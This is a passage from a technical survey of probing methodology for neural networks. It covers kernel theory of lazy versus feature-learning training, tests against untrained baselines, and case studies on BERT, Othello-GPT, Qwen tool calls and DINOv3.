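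A second experiment used Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The model had to distinguish five characters after seeing one example of each, so chance accuracy was 20%. Yang and Hu first trained it on many tasks of this kind. The conjugate kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer reached 47.60%, and its NTK reached 47.82%. An infinitely wide µP network reached 66.42% even though it was linear, so learning features helped accuracy more here than nonlinearity did. Finite µP networks improved from 64.54% with 8 units to 66.31% with 128, close to the infinite-width result.

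The Omniglot experiment shows that the advantage of feature learning can persist at infinite width, but it is not a probing experiment, because the readout carried over from the earlier training. Both experiments used networks simple enough to calculate the infinite-width limit exactly, so the figures may not hold for deep nonlinear networks.

### Placing a given network

A single network of finite width is never exactly lazy, and its parameterization alone is not enough to tell how far it is from the lazy limit. The following steps therefore combine the theory's predictions with measurements of the network.

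1. **Identify the parameterization.** Find out how the initial output weights and the learning rate of each layer depend on the width. µP and mean-field networks should keep learning features as they get wider. Networks in the NTK parameterization, or in the standard one with a learning rate proportional to $1/N$, should become lazier. Include any constant that multiplies the output, since a large one makes even a narrow network lazy.

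2. **Check the learning rate and the length of training.** The lazy scaling assumes that training time does not grow with the width. Chizat and colleagues' bound on the distance between a network and its linearization grows with the square of the number of steps, so long training weakens the guarantee. Yang and Hu also mention earlier work in which a large learning rate moved a network out of the lazy regime after a time that grew with the logarithm of the width.

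3. **Measure the kernel's change from the initial checkpoint.** Run the probe's held-out inputs through the initial and the final weights. Compute both centred Gram matrices, scale each so that its squared entries sum to 1, and take the square root of the summed squared differences between them. This distance ignores changes in the overall size of the activations, which a tuned penalty can offset. It is also more sensitive to small changes than the cosine between the matrices (CKA), because a distance of 0.03 corresponds to a CKA of 0.9995. For comparison, compute the same distance between two untrained copies. If the initial checkpoint is missing, the random seed may be enough to recreate it.

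4. **Follow the probe score across widths.** Train the network at several widths, keeping the parameterization, the number of probe examples and the inputs the same. At each width, subtract the probe score at initialization from the score after training, using the same seed for both and a penalty tuned separately for each. In the lazy regime, the difference should eventually halve each time the width doubles. In a feature-learning network it should settle at a constant value, which may be zero for some properties.

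A pretrained model usually comes in only one or a few widths, so the kernel's change is often the only direct evidence of feature learning. The change should be measured at the probed layer, because early layers can stay close to their initial state while later ones change. The reverse should not happen in very wide fully connected networks. Yang and Hu prove that a parameterization that allows feature learning in one layer also allows it in all later hidden layers.

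If training has barely changed the kernel but a regularized probe scores much higher on the trained network than on the initial one, the two probes probably used different preprocessing, penalties or normalization. If training has changed the kernel a lot, the score for a given property could have risen or fallen, and only comparing the probes can show which.

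## Testing a trained network against untrained copies

How to interpret a probe score depends on the baseline. A trained network's score can be far above chance but no higher than an untrained copy's. Even a score that is higher than the untrained copy's can be no higher than that of a probe on the raw input.

### Choosing the baseline

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of an embedding table and a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a fully connected layer. Researchers can create an untrained baseline by redrawing all the weights or only those in the blocks. Comparing the trained network with the first baseline measures the effect of training all the weights, while the second baseline keeps the trained embeddings and so measures only what training the blocks adds.

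| Baseline | What a higher score on the trained network suggests |
|---|---|
| Chance, or the most common class | The activations carry some information about the property |
| The same activations with shuffled labels | The probe found a real relation and did not just fit noise |
| Raw inputs or embeddings | The layers made the property easier to read than it was in the input |
| All weights redrawn | Training made the property easier to read |
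| Blocks redrawn, trained embeddings kept | Training the blocks helped, beyond what the trained embeddings already provide |
| The computed kernel | The trained layer does better than a very wide untrained one would |

A probe that beats chance or shuffled labels is no evidence of training, since a probe on raw pixels can do both. Language researchers noticed this problem early. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Conneau and colleagues (2018) and by Hewitt and Manning (2019) in which probes recovered information from randomized embeddings with surprisingly high accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control tasks, described earlier, don't address this problem.

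The strictest baseline varies from case to case. In the XOR example, a probe on an untrained layer is more accurate than a probe on the raw inputs. In a deep network, random layers can lose information, and the probe on the raw inputs is then more accurate than the one on the untrained copy. A researcher who claims that trained layers made a property easier to read should compare them with both baselines.

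*Dead Salmons* also suggests redrawing the weights of a single block, probing partly trained checkpoints, and applying a random rotation to the activations. Probing partly trained checkpoints helps show when in training the score rose. A random rotation leaves a ridge probe's predictions unchanged, so it can only test claims about individual units.

### A p-value from untrained copies

To turn the comparison into a test, the researcher initializes $B$ copies with fresh random weights and fits the same probe to each. If the trained network scores $s$ and copy $b$ scores $s_b$, the Monte Carlo p-value is

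$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : s_b \ge s\}}{B+1}.$$

If training had no effect on the score, the trained network's score would be one more draw from the same distribution as the untrained copies' scores. Each of the $B+1$ places in the ranking would be equally likely, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would be at most 5% for any number of copies. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself and keeps the p-value above zero.

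With $B$ untrained copies, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100. This minimum becomes a problem when a researcher tests many layers. With 12 layers, the Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by 12, so the smallest possible corrected p-value with 100 copies is about 0.12. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 239 copies.

Running one test for the whole network takes less compute. The researcher standardizes the scores at each layer, using the mean and standard deviation over all $B+1$ networks, then takes each network's highest standardized score and applies the formula to these maxima.

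The test treats the weights as random and the inputs as fixed. A different sample of sentences or images could produce a different gap, so the researcher also needs a confidence interval from resampling the inputs. If the inputs come in groups, such as words from the same document, the resampling should keep each group together.

### Why a small gap can be highly significant

Scores vary less between seeds in wider networks, so the same gap can be insignificant in a narrow network and significant in a wide one. Suppose the trained network scores 0.81, and the untrained copies average 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.02. About 7 of 100 copies would reach 0.81, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. If a network four times as wide has half the standard deviation, probably none of its 100 copies would reach 0.81. The p-value would then be 0.0099, although the gap is still 0.03.

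A mismatch in the procedure can create a significant gap between a trained network and its untrained copies. For example, a fixed ridge penalty can understate the score of an untrained vision model. The resulting gap need not shrink with width as the differences between copies do, so it will be significant in a wide enough network. Lazy training does not have this effect, because it changes the Gram matrix by an amount that shrinks faster with width than the differences between copies.

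Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the untrained scores does not help, because this ratio also grows as the copies become more alike. It is better to report the gap in the units of the score and as a share of the possible improvement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calls the distance from a baseline to the highest achievable score *headroom* and reports how much of it a probe recovers. In the example, the trained network recovers $0.03/0.22$, or 14%, of the headroom above its untrained copies.

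### Sentiment, parts of speech and place names

*Dead Salmons* applied the p-value test to two language models. It begins with a demonstration on an untrained copy of BERT, a language model from 2018. The experimenters averaged the activations over each of 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, then correlated the principal components of these averages with whether the sentence was positive or negative. They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some correlations were significant at the 5% level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

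The first full test used 1,000 IMDb sentences and 100 untrained copies. Every layer of the trained BERT scored far above chance, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from those of the untrained copies. The gap between the trained and untrained scores grew towards the later layers.

The kernel of the embedding layer helps explain the copies' success. In an untrained copy, each word has an independent random embedding. If $f_w(x)$ is the share of sentence $x$ that consists of the word $w$, the inner product of two averaged embeddings is approximately

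$$\bar e(x)^\top \bar e(x') \approx \sigma^2 \sum_w f_w(x)\, f_w(x'),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the squared length of an embedding. Products between different words average to zero. Two sentences are therefore similar if they share words, and a probe on the untrained copy works roughly like a classifier on word counts. Such classifiers can do well on film reviews, where words like "awful" and "wonderful" often reveal the sentiment. BERT also adds a vector for each position, but the average of these vectors depends only on the length of the sentence.

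Training BERT may have made sentiment easier to read despite this result. Tenfold cross-validation on 1,000 sentences leaves 900 for fitting the probe, and BERT's layers have 768 units. Because these numbers are close, a weakly penalized probe would be near its error peak, where variation between copies can hide a real gap. The gap also rises in the later layers, which suggests that a test with more sentences might find a difference.

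The second test used part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb, for the words of 500 sentences. The trained network's accuracy peaked in the middle layers, the only layers where it was significantly higher than that of 100 untrained copies. This lead was much smaller than the network's lead over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

*Dead Salmons* warns against concluding that the other layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already in the word embeddings and survives the random layers. Most words have one usual tag, and a random embedding is enough for the probe to recognize a word it was fitted on. Random embeddings don't help with new words, because the embeddings of different words are unrelated. Scoring seen and unseen words separately would therefore make the effect of training easier to detect.

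The third test partly replicated work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who probed language models for the locations of places. Ridge probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, averaged over the tokens of each place name. The 100 untrained copies had random weights in their transformer blocks but kept the trained embeddings.

The trained embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 at the last layer. By the last layers, the trained blocks scored about 25 standard deviations above the copies.

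This comparison mixes two effects of training. Trained blocks could beat the random ones merely by preserving the information in the embeddings. A last layer with an $R^2$ of 0.45 would beat the copies' 0.38 but only match the embeddings. The trained layers have to exceed 0.45 to show that the blocks made location easier to read. Redrawing the embeddings too would show how much of the 0.45 comes from training, and how much from fragments such as "ville" that place names in the same region often share.

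### An untrained network can reveal position

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) studied Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The model ran as a customer-service agent that looks up and changes orders by calling software tools. Later calls often depend on earlier ones, such as when an agent looks up a customer's ID and then uses it to fetch an order.

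The probe predicted, for every pair of calls in a session, whether the later call used the output of the earlier one. Sun and Kazakov counted a pair as dependent if at least four consecutive characters of the earlier output reappeared in the later call. They obtained 1,129 pairs from 105 sessions. For each call, they took the activations of the residual stream, the running sum to which each block adds its output, and averaged them over seven layers. The probe was a penalized logistic regression on the activations for both calls, 10,240 numbers in all. They held out one session at a time for testing.

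They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen dependent pair above a randomly chosen independent one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained activations, shuffled labels (average) | 0.491 |
| Untrained embedding layer | 0.533 |
| Untrained activations and position | 0.738 |
| Untrained activations | 0.755 |
| Position only | 0.792 |
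| Position and tool names | 0.823 |
| Position, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 |
| Trained activations | 0.869 |
| Trained activations and position | 0.869 |

The untrained copy's 0.755 is well above its own shuffled-label baseline, but a probe that received only five numbers describing the sequence of the calls, and no activations, reached 0.792. Customer-service sessions follow a routine of finding the customer, fetching the order and changing it, so the sequence of the calls predicts much of the dependency structure. Without further controls, a researcher could report from the 0.755 that the untrained network represents dependencies between calls.

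None of the 500 label shuffles reached the trained network's score. Sun and Kazakov report this as $p < 10^{-4}$, but the smallest p-value the Monte Carlo formula can give with 500 shuffles is $1/501$, or about 0.002.

The untrained network gets position information through its attention layers. Qwen uses rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors used to compute attention scores by an angle that depends on each token's position, so the score for two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Sun and Kazakov attribute the untrained network's signal to this encoding. As evidence, they cite the embedding layer, which comes before any rotation and scored only 0.533.

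Causal attention could produce the same pattern, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. With random weights, attention is often close to a plain average, so the output for the tenth token averages ten vectors and the output for the thousandth averages a thousand. Averages of more vectors tend to be smaller and change less from token to token, which reveals position even without rotation. An untrained copy without rotary encoding would show how much each mechanism contributes.

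### Conditional probing

Position is a nuisance variable here because it predicts the property without being part of it. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and three colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how much the activations add to a baseline such as position. The researcher fits one probe to the baseline features alone and another to the baseline features and activations together, then takes the difference between their scores.

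Sun and Kazakov found a contribution of $+0.078$ for the trained network, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.032 to 0.127. For the untrained copy it was $-0.053$, with an interval from $-0.101$ to $-0.007$. They attribute the difference of 0.131 to training. The intervals come from resampling sessions, so they do not cover variation between random initializations.

The negative contribution suggests a problem with the probe, because extra features should not hurt an ideal probe with unlimited data. The positional features may make up too little of the combined Gram matrix. Concatenating two sets of features adds their Gram matrices, and standardization gives every feature the same variance, so the five positional features supply only 5/10,245 of the total. The probe would need large weights to use them strongly, and the penalty discourages large weights. This would also explain why adding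 position to the trained activations left the AUROC at 0.869.

Leaving the positional features unpenalized, or scaling them up, would fix this. Without that correction, 0.131 probably overstates the effect of training. A more cautious estimate is the trained network's lead of 0.077 over position alone, or of 0.039 over the strongest baseline that uses no activations. Sun and Kazakov's result is still positive in both comparisons, but these leads are much smaller than the gap of 0.378 to shuffled labels.

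The baseline also depends on how the researcher defines the property. Under a stricter definition that counted a dependency only if a later call reused an ID of the right type, the score from position alone fell to 0.658 and the probe's score rose to 0.947. On a different benchmark, in which the model writes its whole plan at once, position alone predicted indirect dependencies with an AUROC of 0.891, and adding the activations did not detectably improve the prediction.

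### Concepts in isolated words

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, found almost no detectable concepts in untrained language models. They gave each model single tokens and looked for individual dimensions of the residual stream whose sign separates the words for a concept from the rest of the vocabulary. The 175 concepts included animals, emotions and professions. They scored each concept by the balanced accuracy of its best dimension and counted it as detectable if the score was at least 0.75.

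| Model | Average score, untrained | Average score, trained | Concepts detectable untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 |

Chance is higher than 0.5 here because the score is the highest among thousands of dimensions. If the signs were random, the best of 2,560 dimensions would score about 0.63 on 50 words. Nalagatla and colleagues measured similar values for random sets of words in the trained models. The untrained Qwen and Gemma networks therefore score no better than chance.

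Nalagatla and colleagues attribute what remains to similarity between the input embeddings. Chance is a simpler explanation, because random embeddings of different tokens have no systematic similarity. Chance could also account for Mistral's 11 concepts. Mistral has a smaller vocabulary, so fewer of the words for a concept are single tokens, and smaller sets of words agree in sign by accident more often.

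The experiment used one random seed and no fitted probe, but the kernel predicts the same result for a linear probe. When every input is a single token with its own random embedding, all pairs of different inputs are about equally similar, so the labels of the training words carry no information about a new word. A probe that generalizes to new isolated words is therefore good evidence of training. Generalizing to new sentences may not be, because different sentences can share words, as they did in the IMDb test.

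### One board, two codings

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs to the mover's colour. The network sees only the list of moves. Training on 20 million random games reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal from 93.29% to 0.01%.

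Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Across the eight layers, the error was 26.7% to 28.9% for an untrained network and 20.4% to 23.1% for the trained one, so training improved accuracy by only 5 to 7 percentage points. A probe with one hidden layer had an error of about 26% on the untrained network and as little as 1.7% on the trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board nonlinearly.

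Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. Instead of black and white, their probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes now reached up to 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own copy of the network and compared the two codings layer by layer:

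| Layer | Black, white, empty | Mine, yours, empty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

Coding a disc by colour and coding it by owner give the same information if the current turn is also known. Translating between them is an XOR problem, because "mine" means black on black's turn and white on white's turn. If each quantity is written as +1 or −1, a disc's colour is the product of its owner and the current turn, which no linear function of the two can compute. A linear probe can therefore decode the owner almost perfectly and still fail to decode the colour.

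The black-and-white linear probes on the trained networks score between 75% and 80%, which is close to what a probe could score without any information about disc colour. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on $53\% + 47\%/2$, or about 76%, of squares. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, so it is no surprise that probes on an untrained network already score 71% to 73%.

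Hazineh and colleagues found a likely mechanism for the second coding. Many of the trained network's attention heads attend to alternate moves, some to those of the player about to move and others to the opponent's. Each of these heads in effect collects one player's moves, so the blocks only have to account for the flips. A network with random attention averages over both players' moves. Even a one-layer network developed these heads, and its probe score was similar to that of the first layer in deeper networks.

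*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that chess models show the same dependence on coding. Linear probes succeeded for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black. The paper's own probes used only positions where it was white's turn. The two codings are identical there, so restricting the data to one player's turns is a simple way to avoid the problem. Easy squares did little to inflate the score. Leaving out empty squares and the starting position lowered the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.99 to 0.98.

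### The missing untrained score for "mine" and "yours"

Nanda and colleagues report accuracies between 33.9% and 37.0% for a probe on a randomly initialized network, but they don't state which coding the probe used. These figures are implausibly low. Always guessing the most likely state of each square at each point in the game gives 61.8% in the same table, and Li and colleagues' probe on an untrained network got over 71%. Uniform guessing among three classes would score about one third, so a fault in fitting the probe seems more likely than a lack of information in the activations. Against this baseline, training would appear to have raised the score by more than 60 points.

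There is thus no reliable published figure for the untrained network under the second coding. The kernel gives little reason to expect a much higher score than under the first. A probe can easily read which moves have occurred from random layers, because those layers average over the moves. But who placed a disc also depends on when the move occurred, and whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" depends on both that and the current turn. Properties that combine several parts of the input in this way usually lie on weak modes, and a layer of 512 units can't represent many of those. A score in the seventies is a reasonable guess for the untrained network, but it would be easy to measure.

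*How High Is 0.6?* computes a different baseline from the moves alone, without any network. This floor is the accuracy possible when the board is predicted from where discs were placed, ignoring all flips. For black and white, the linear probe scores 0.745, which is below the floor of about 0.80 derived from the paper's figures. For "mine" and "theirs", the linear probe scores 0.986 and recovers 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy, which implies a floor of roughly 0.82. An untrained network could reach that floor only if the placement of every disc were readable from its activations. Even then, training would have improved the score by about 16 points, compared with the 5 to 7 points that Li and colleagues found for black and white.

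### What lazy training would predict for Othello-GPT

Researchers have disagreed about why this result conflicts with the NTK account of training. One argument is that, in the theory, the units of a layer are independent draws from one distribution, so no unit has a special role, whereas reconstructing a board seems to require knowing which unit does what.

The objection to this argument is that a probe can learn what each unit does after the random weights are drawn. Suppose the input has five pixels and each random unit responds to one of them. All the units come from the same distribution, but a probe can still find the ones that respond to the third pixel. On this view, the conflict with the NTK arises instead because units that detect the state of a square are extremely rare in a random network, and lazy training doesn't make them more common.

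A probe can read XOR from a random ReLU layer even if no single unit computes it, because the probe can combine many units. The rarity of such units therefore doesn't settle whether an untrained network could match a trained one. It is better to measure how much of the property lies on kernel modes that the probe can learn with the available units and examples. Lazy training leaves those modes almost unchanged, so probe accuracy should be nearly the same before and after it. Othello-GPT's probe accuracy of 99.5% for "mine" and "yours" is too high for lazy training to explain, so the network must have learned features, unless it could already account for disc flips before training.

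Another argument is that a layer of independent units can't guarantee that at most two of them are active for any input, and many proposed mechanisms in trained networks need this kind of coordination. This may limit what infinite-width theories can explain about how the network computes the board, but it doesn't prevent a linear probe from reading the result.

This conclusion also depends on how the labels are coded. Someone who had tested only the black and white labels would have seen a gap of a few points and might have classified the network as nearly lazy.

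### Predicting an untrained language model's score

No study appears to have predicted an untrained language model's probe score from its kernel. The studies of BERT, Pythia, Qwen and Othello-GPT all measured this score instead. Park and colleagues came closest with their kernel accuracies for image networks, but they used these to rank architectures and did not compare probes before and after training.

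For a transformer, measuring probe accuracy on untrained copies is easier than predicting it from the kernel. The kernel has a fixed value only with infinitely many attention heads, and with softmax, computing even that value requires sampling. An untrained copy needs just one pass over the inputs. *Dead Salmons* points out that 20 copies are enough for a test at the 5% level, and that several baselines that need less compute, such as shuffled labels, can reuse stored activations.

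Simple baselines can partly predict the probe accuracy of untrained copies without running any network. For activations averaged over a text, ridge regression on word counts approximates a probe on the untrained embedding layer. For a property of individual words, the equivalent baseline predicts each word's most common label in the training data. Adding the word's position or the text's length accounts for the other information that passes easily through random blocks.

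If the untrained copies score about as well as this simple model, shared words and positions are enough to explain their score. A higher score suggests that the random blocks also make combinations of words readable by the probe. If they score lower, the likely causes are a layer with too few units, information lost in the random blocks, or a badly chosen penalty.

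## When probe scores match but representations differ

Training can change how a network represents a property even when the trained network and its untrained copies get the same probe score. *FactoryBench* (2026), however, treats matching scores as evidence that Qwen3-4B, a language model probed for faults in industrial machines, had learned no representation of fault type. At every depth, probes identified the type of fault as well from an untrained network as from the trained one.

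Equal scores support only the narrower conclusion that training did not make the fault type easier for this probe to read. Training may still have changed how much of the activations' variance depends on the fault type. For example, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained four-layer networks to report two properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. A linear probe could read the easy property from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so training could barely raise the score. But the variance this property explained kept growing long after the network had learned it. By the end of training, the two largest principal components of the last hidden layer separated the inputs by the easy property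 alone.

### A small part of the activations or most of them

Targets with the same probe score can account for different shares of the activations' variance. In the four-input example, an unpenalized probe decodes both coordinates and their XOR perfectly from a random ReLU layer. After centring, each coordinate accounts for $1.000/2.363$, or 42%, of the variance, while XOR accounts for only 15%.

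Kutluozen and colleagues describe two extremes. In what they call a linear world model, the activations are a linear function of the probed properties plus a small remainder. In a rich random expansion of the input, a probe can read the properties just as well, but most of the variance in the activations is unrelated to the properties.

Their proof that a random expansion can make properties readable also gives a sufficient number of features. If each of $k$ properties has a norm of at most $R$ in the kernel's function space, and no random feature exceeds $B$ in size, then with

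$$d \ge \frac{k\,B^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

features, some linear readout has a total mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Like Rudi and Rosasco's bound, this one is very loose for properties with a large norm. For the property in the earlier 768-unit example, guaranteeing an error of 10% of the variance with 90% probability would take at least 1.6 million units. The proposition shows only that a good readout exists, not that a probe trained on a limited number of labels will find it. Predicting an actual score still requires the learning-curve formula.

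### Reverse predictivity and its ceiling

To distinguish the two extremes, Kutluozen and colleagues reverse the regression to predict the activations from the properties. The idea comes from neuroscience, where *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) used it to compare vision models with monkey visual cortex. The models predicted the recorded neurons fairly well, but the neurons could not predict many of the models' units. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions.

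Let $y(x)$ hold the values of the properties for input $x$, and let $h(x)$ be the activations. The reverse $R^2$ is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x) - A\,y(x) - b\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x) - \mathbb{E}h\|^2},$$

where least squares determines $A$ and $b$. It gives the share of the activations' variance that is linear in the properties. If two of a layer's 768 units held two properties and the others held unrelated signals of the same variance, the probe's $R^2$ would be 1 and the reverse $R^2$ would be $2/768$, or 0.003.

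For a single property, the reverse $R^2$ follows from the eigenvalues and the target alignment. The property explains $y^\top K y/\|y\|^2$ of the activations' summed squares, and the total is the trace of the centred Gram matrix $K$, so

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i W_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

The reverse $R^2$ values for uncorrelated properties can be summed. The conjugate kernel therefore predicts both the reverse $R^2$ and the probe score of an untrained network. Unlike the probe score, the reverse $R^2$ does not depend on the number of labels, apart from estimation error.

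In the earlier worked example, 10 strong modes had eigenvalues of 0.05 each and 490 weak modes shared the remaining 0.5. A property with 95% of its variance on the strong modes has a reverse $R^2$ of 0.048, although a probe with 400 examples reaches 0.99. The low value comes mostly from the spectrum, because no single property could exceed 0.05 here. Kutluozen and colleagues prove the general ceiling

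$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\sum_{i\le r}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i},$$

where $r$ is the number of properties left after removing any that are linear combinations of the others. The example's property reaches 95% of its ceiling. A property with 60% of its variance on the strong modes reaches 61%.

### Spectral concentration and transfer

Spectral concentration measures whether the properties occupy the leading directions of the activations, regardless of how much variance those directions carry. The researcher keeps the $r$ largest principal components, rescales each to unit variance and computes the reverse $R^2$ again. For uncorrelated properties, this equals

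$$\mathrm{SC} = \frac1r\sum_{i\le r}\sum_j W_i^{(j)},$$

where $W_i^{(j)}$ is the alignment of property $j$ with mode $i$. For a single property, it is simply the alignment with the first mode. Keeping more than $r$ components lowers the value for any network. In an exact linear world model of three properties with a little noise, it is above 0.95 with three components and below 0.30 with 64.

Kutluozen and colleagues also test transfer by fitting a probe under one condition and scoring it under another, where the property is the same but the inputs look different. A probe that relies on details specific to the first condition will fail in the second. The kernel can also predict how well a probe on an untrained network transfers, using the inner products between inputs from the two conditions.

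A low value on any of these checks is evidence against a linear world model, but a high value does not establish one. Each check also needs its own untrained baseline, because a high value alone does not show that training produced it.

### A simulation with known properties

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the checks on two variables drawn uniformly from a square. Each network had two weight layers with a ReLU between them, and its input was a fixed set of 256 random cosine functions of the variables rather than the variables themselves. The researchers compared untrained networks with networks trained to output the variables.

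With about 100 units or more, probe scores no longer distinguished the untrained network from a trained one, but the untrained network's reverse $R^2$ stayed near 0.2. At 1,024 units, training raised the reverse $R^2$ to 0.78, or to 0.99 with strong weight decay. Both trained networks had a probe $R^2$ of 1.000. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which are needed to read a variable from a direction with little variance, so it favours giving the variables more variance.

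Kutluozen and colleagues expected the untrained value to approach zero as the layer widened, and they attribute the plateau to finite width. But the plateau would probably remain at infinite width, because the conjugate kernel's reverse $R^2$ is zero only if the variables have no component on any mode with a positive eigenvalue. The two variables already explained 25% of the variance of the 256 cosines, so a value near 20% after a random layer is unsurprising.

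The other two checks separated the networks less well at large widths. For untrained networks, spectral concentration rose from 0.16 with 4 units to 0.71 with 1,024, compared with 1.00 after training with weight decay. In the transfer test, the probe learned from the middle of the square and predicted points further out. With 1,024 units, its $R^2$ was 0.89 on the untrained network and 1.00 on the trained one.

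### DINOv3 and two drawing styles

The main experiment used DINOv3, a family of vision transformers trained on unlabelled photographs. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes, each with four people and two animals, and rendered each set of positions in both an underwater and a Western style. The probes predicted the figures' 12 coordinates from the 768 numbers that the base-sized DINOv3 uses to summarize an image.

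With a fixed ridge penalty, the probe's $R^2$ was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy. But the untrained activations had 14 to 29 times less variance, so the same penalty restricted their probe much more. Tuning the penalty raised the untrained score to 0.66 and the trained one only to 0.91, which cut the gap from 0.55 to 0.25.

The reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained one, and tuning the penalty hardly changed either value. Spectral concentration was 0.26 for the trained network and 0.03 for the untrained one. Training therefore moved the coordinates towards the leading directions, but most of the variance was still unrelated to the coordinates. The table gives averages over the two styles with tuned penalties. ResNet-50 is a larger network from the same family as the ResNet-18 discussed earlier.

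| Input to the probe | Probe $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, trained | 0.91 | 0.188 | 0.31 |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.66 | 0.023 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, trained | 0.93 | 0.325 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.95 | 0.220 | 0.49 |
| Raw pixels, 32 × 32 | 0.995 | 0.166 | 0.42 |

The two ResNet-50 networks have nearly equal probe scores, but the trained one has a clearly higher reverse $R^2$. Dividing by the ceiling removes most of this difference, so the difference comes largely from the spectrum. Kutluozen and colleagues treat this comparison with caution because the untrained network used the initial batch normalization averages.

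The raw pixels gave a higher probe score than every network. Each figure moves within its own lane, so its position is almost a linear function of the pixels. DINOv3 made the positions harder to decode linearly than they were in the image, although training prevented most of the loss that random layers would have caused. Its reverse $R^2$ is only slightly above that of the pixels, and its share of the ceiling is lower. Comparing DINOv3 only with untrained copies would not have shown this.

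To test transfer between styles, Kutluozen and colleagues averaged the activations over image patches and measured the correlation between predicted and true positions, because the two styles produce activations of different sizes. Within a style, the correlation was 0.91 for the trained network and 0.51 for the untrained one. Across styles, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.23, so the gap remained about 0.4. The researchers consider this the strongest evidence that DINOv3 learned position itself.

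The absolute performance was modest, though. With the summary activations and the probe's output rescaled for the new style, $R^2$ was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 without training. Transfer also did not separate CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, from its untrained copy, with correlations across styles of 0.34 for CLIP and 0.31 for the copy.

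### When the untrained network has the higher reverse R²

On three standard sets of synthetic or controlled images, the untrained DINOv3 had a higher reverse $R^2$ than the trained one. The probed properties included position, size and colour.

| Dataset | Probe $R^2$, trained / untrained | Reverse $R^2$, trained / untrained | Share of ceiling, trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
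| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

These images show a single object in a plain setting, so a few simple properties determine much of what varies between them. On 3D Shapes, the reverse $R^2$ of the raw pixels is 0.84. A random network that stays close to its input can preserve this structure. Training adds directions for other purposes, which lowers the probed properties' share of the variance.

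The pixels do not explain the result on dSprites, because their reverse $R^2$ is only 0.21. The participation ratio $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which estimates how many modes share the variance, is about two for the untrained network's activations on dSprites. The random layers may have preserved little more than the image's overall brightness, which depends on the size of the white shape on its black background. This is a guess, but a researcher could test it by using brightness as the property.

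On MPI3D, dividing reverse $R^2$ by its ceiling reverses the order of the trained and untrained networks. The trained network spreads its variance over many more modes and has a ceiling of 0.35, compared with 0.96 for the untrained network. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 labelled attributes, trained DINOv3 and CLIP networks reached 28% to 36% of their ceilings, while untrained ones reached 7% to 11%. The advantage of untrained networks therefore seems to depend on the images being simple. Reverse $R^2$ also does not rank networks by quality, since larger trained DINOv3 models had higher probe scores but lower reverse $R^2$ on the drawn scenes.

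### Separating spectrum from alignment

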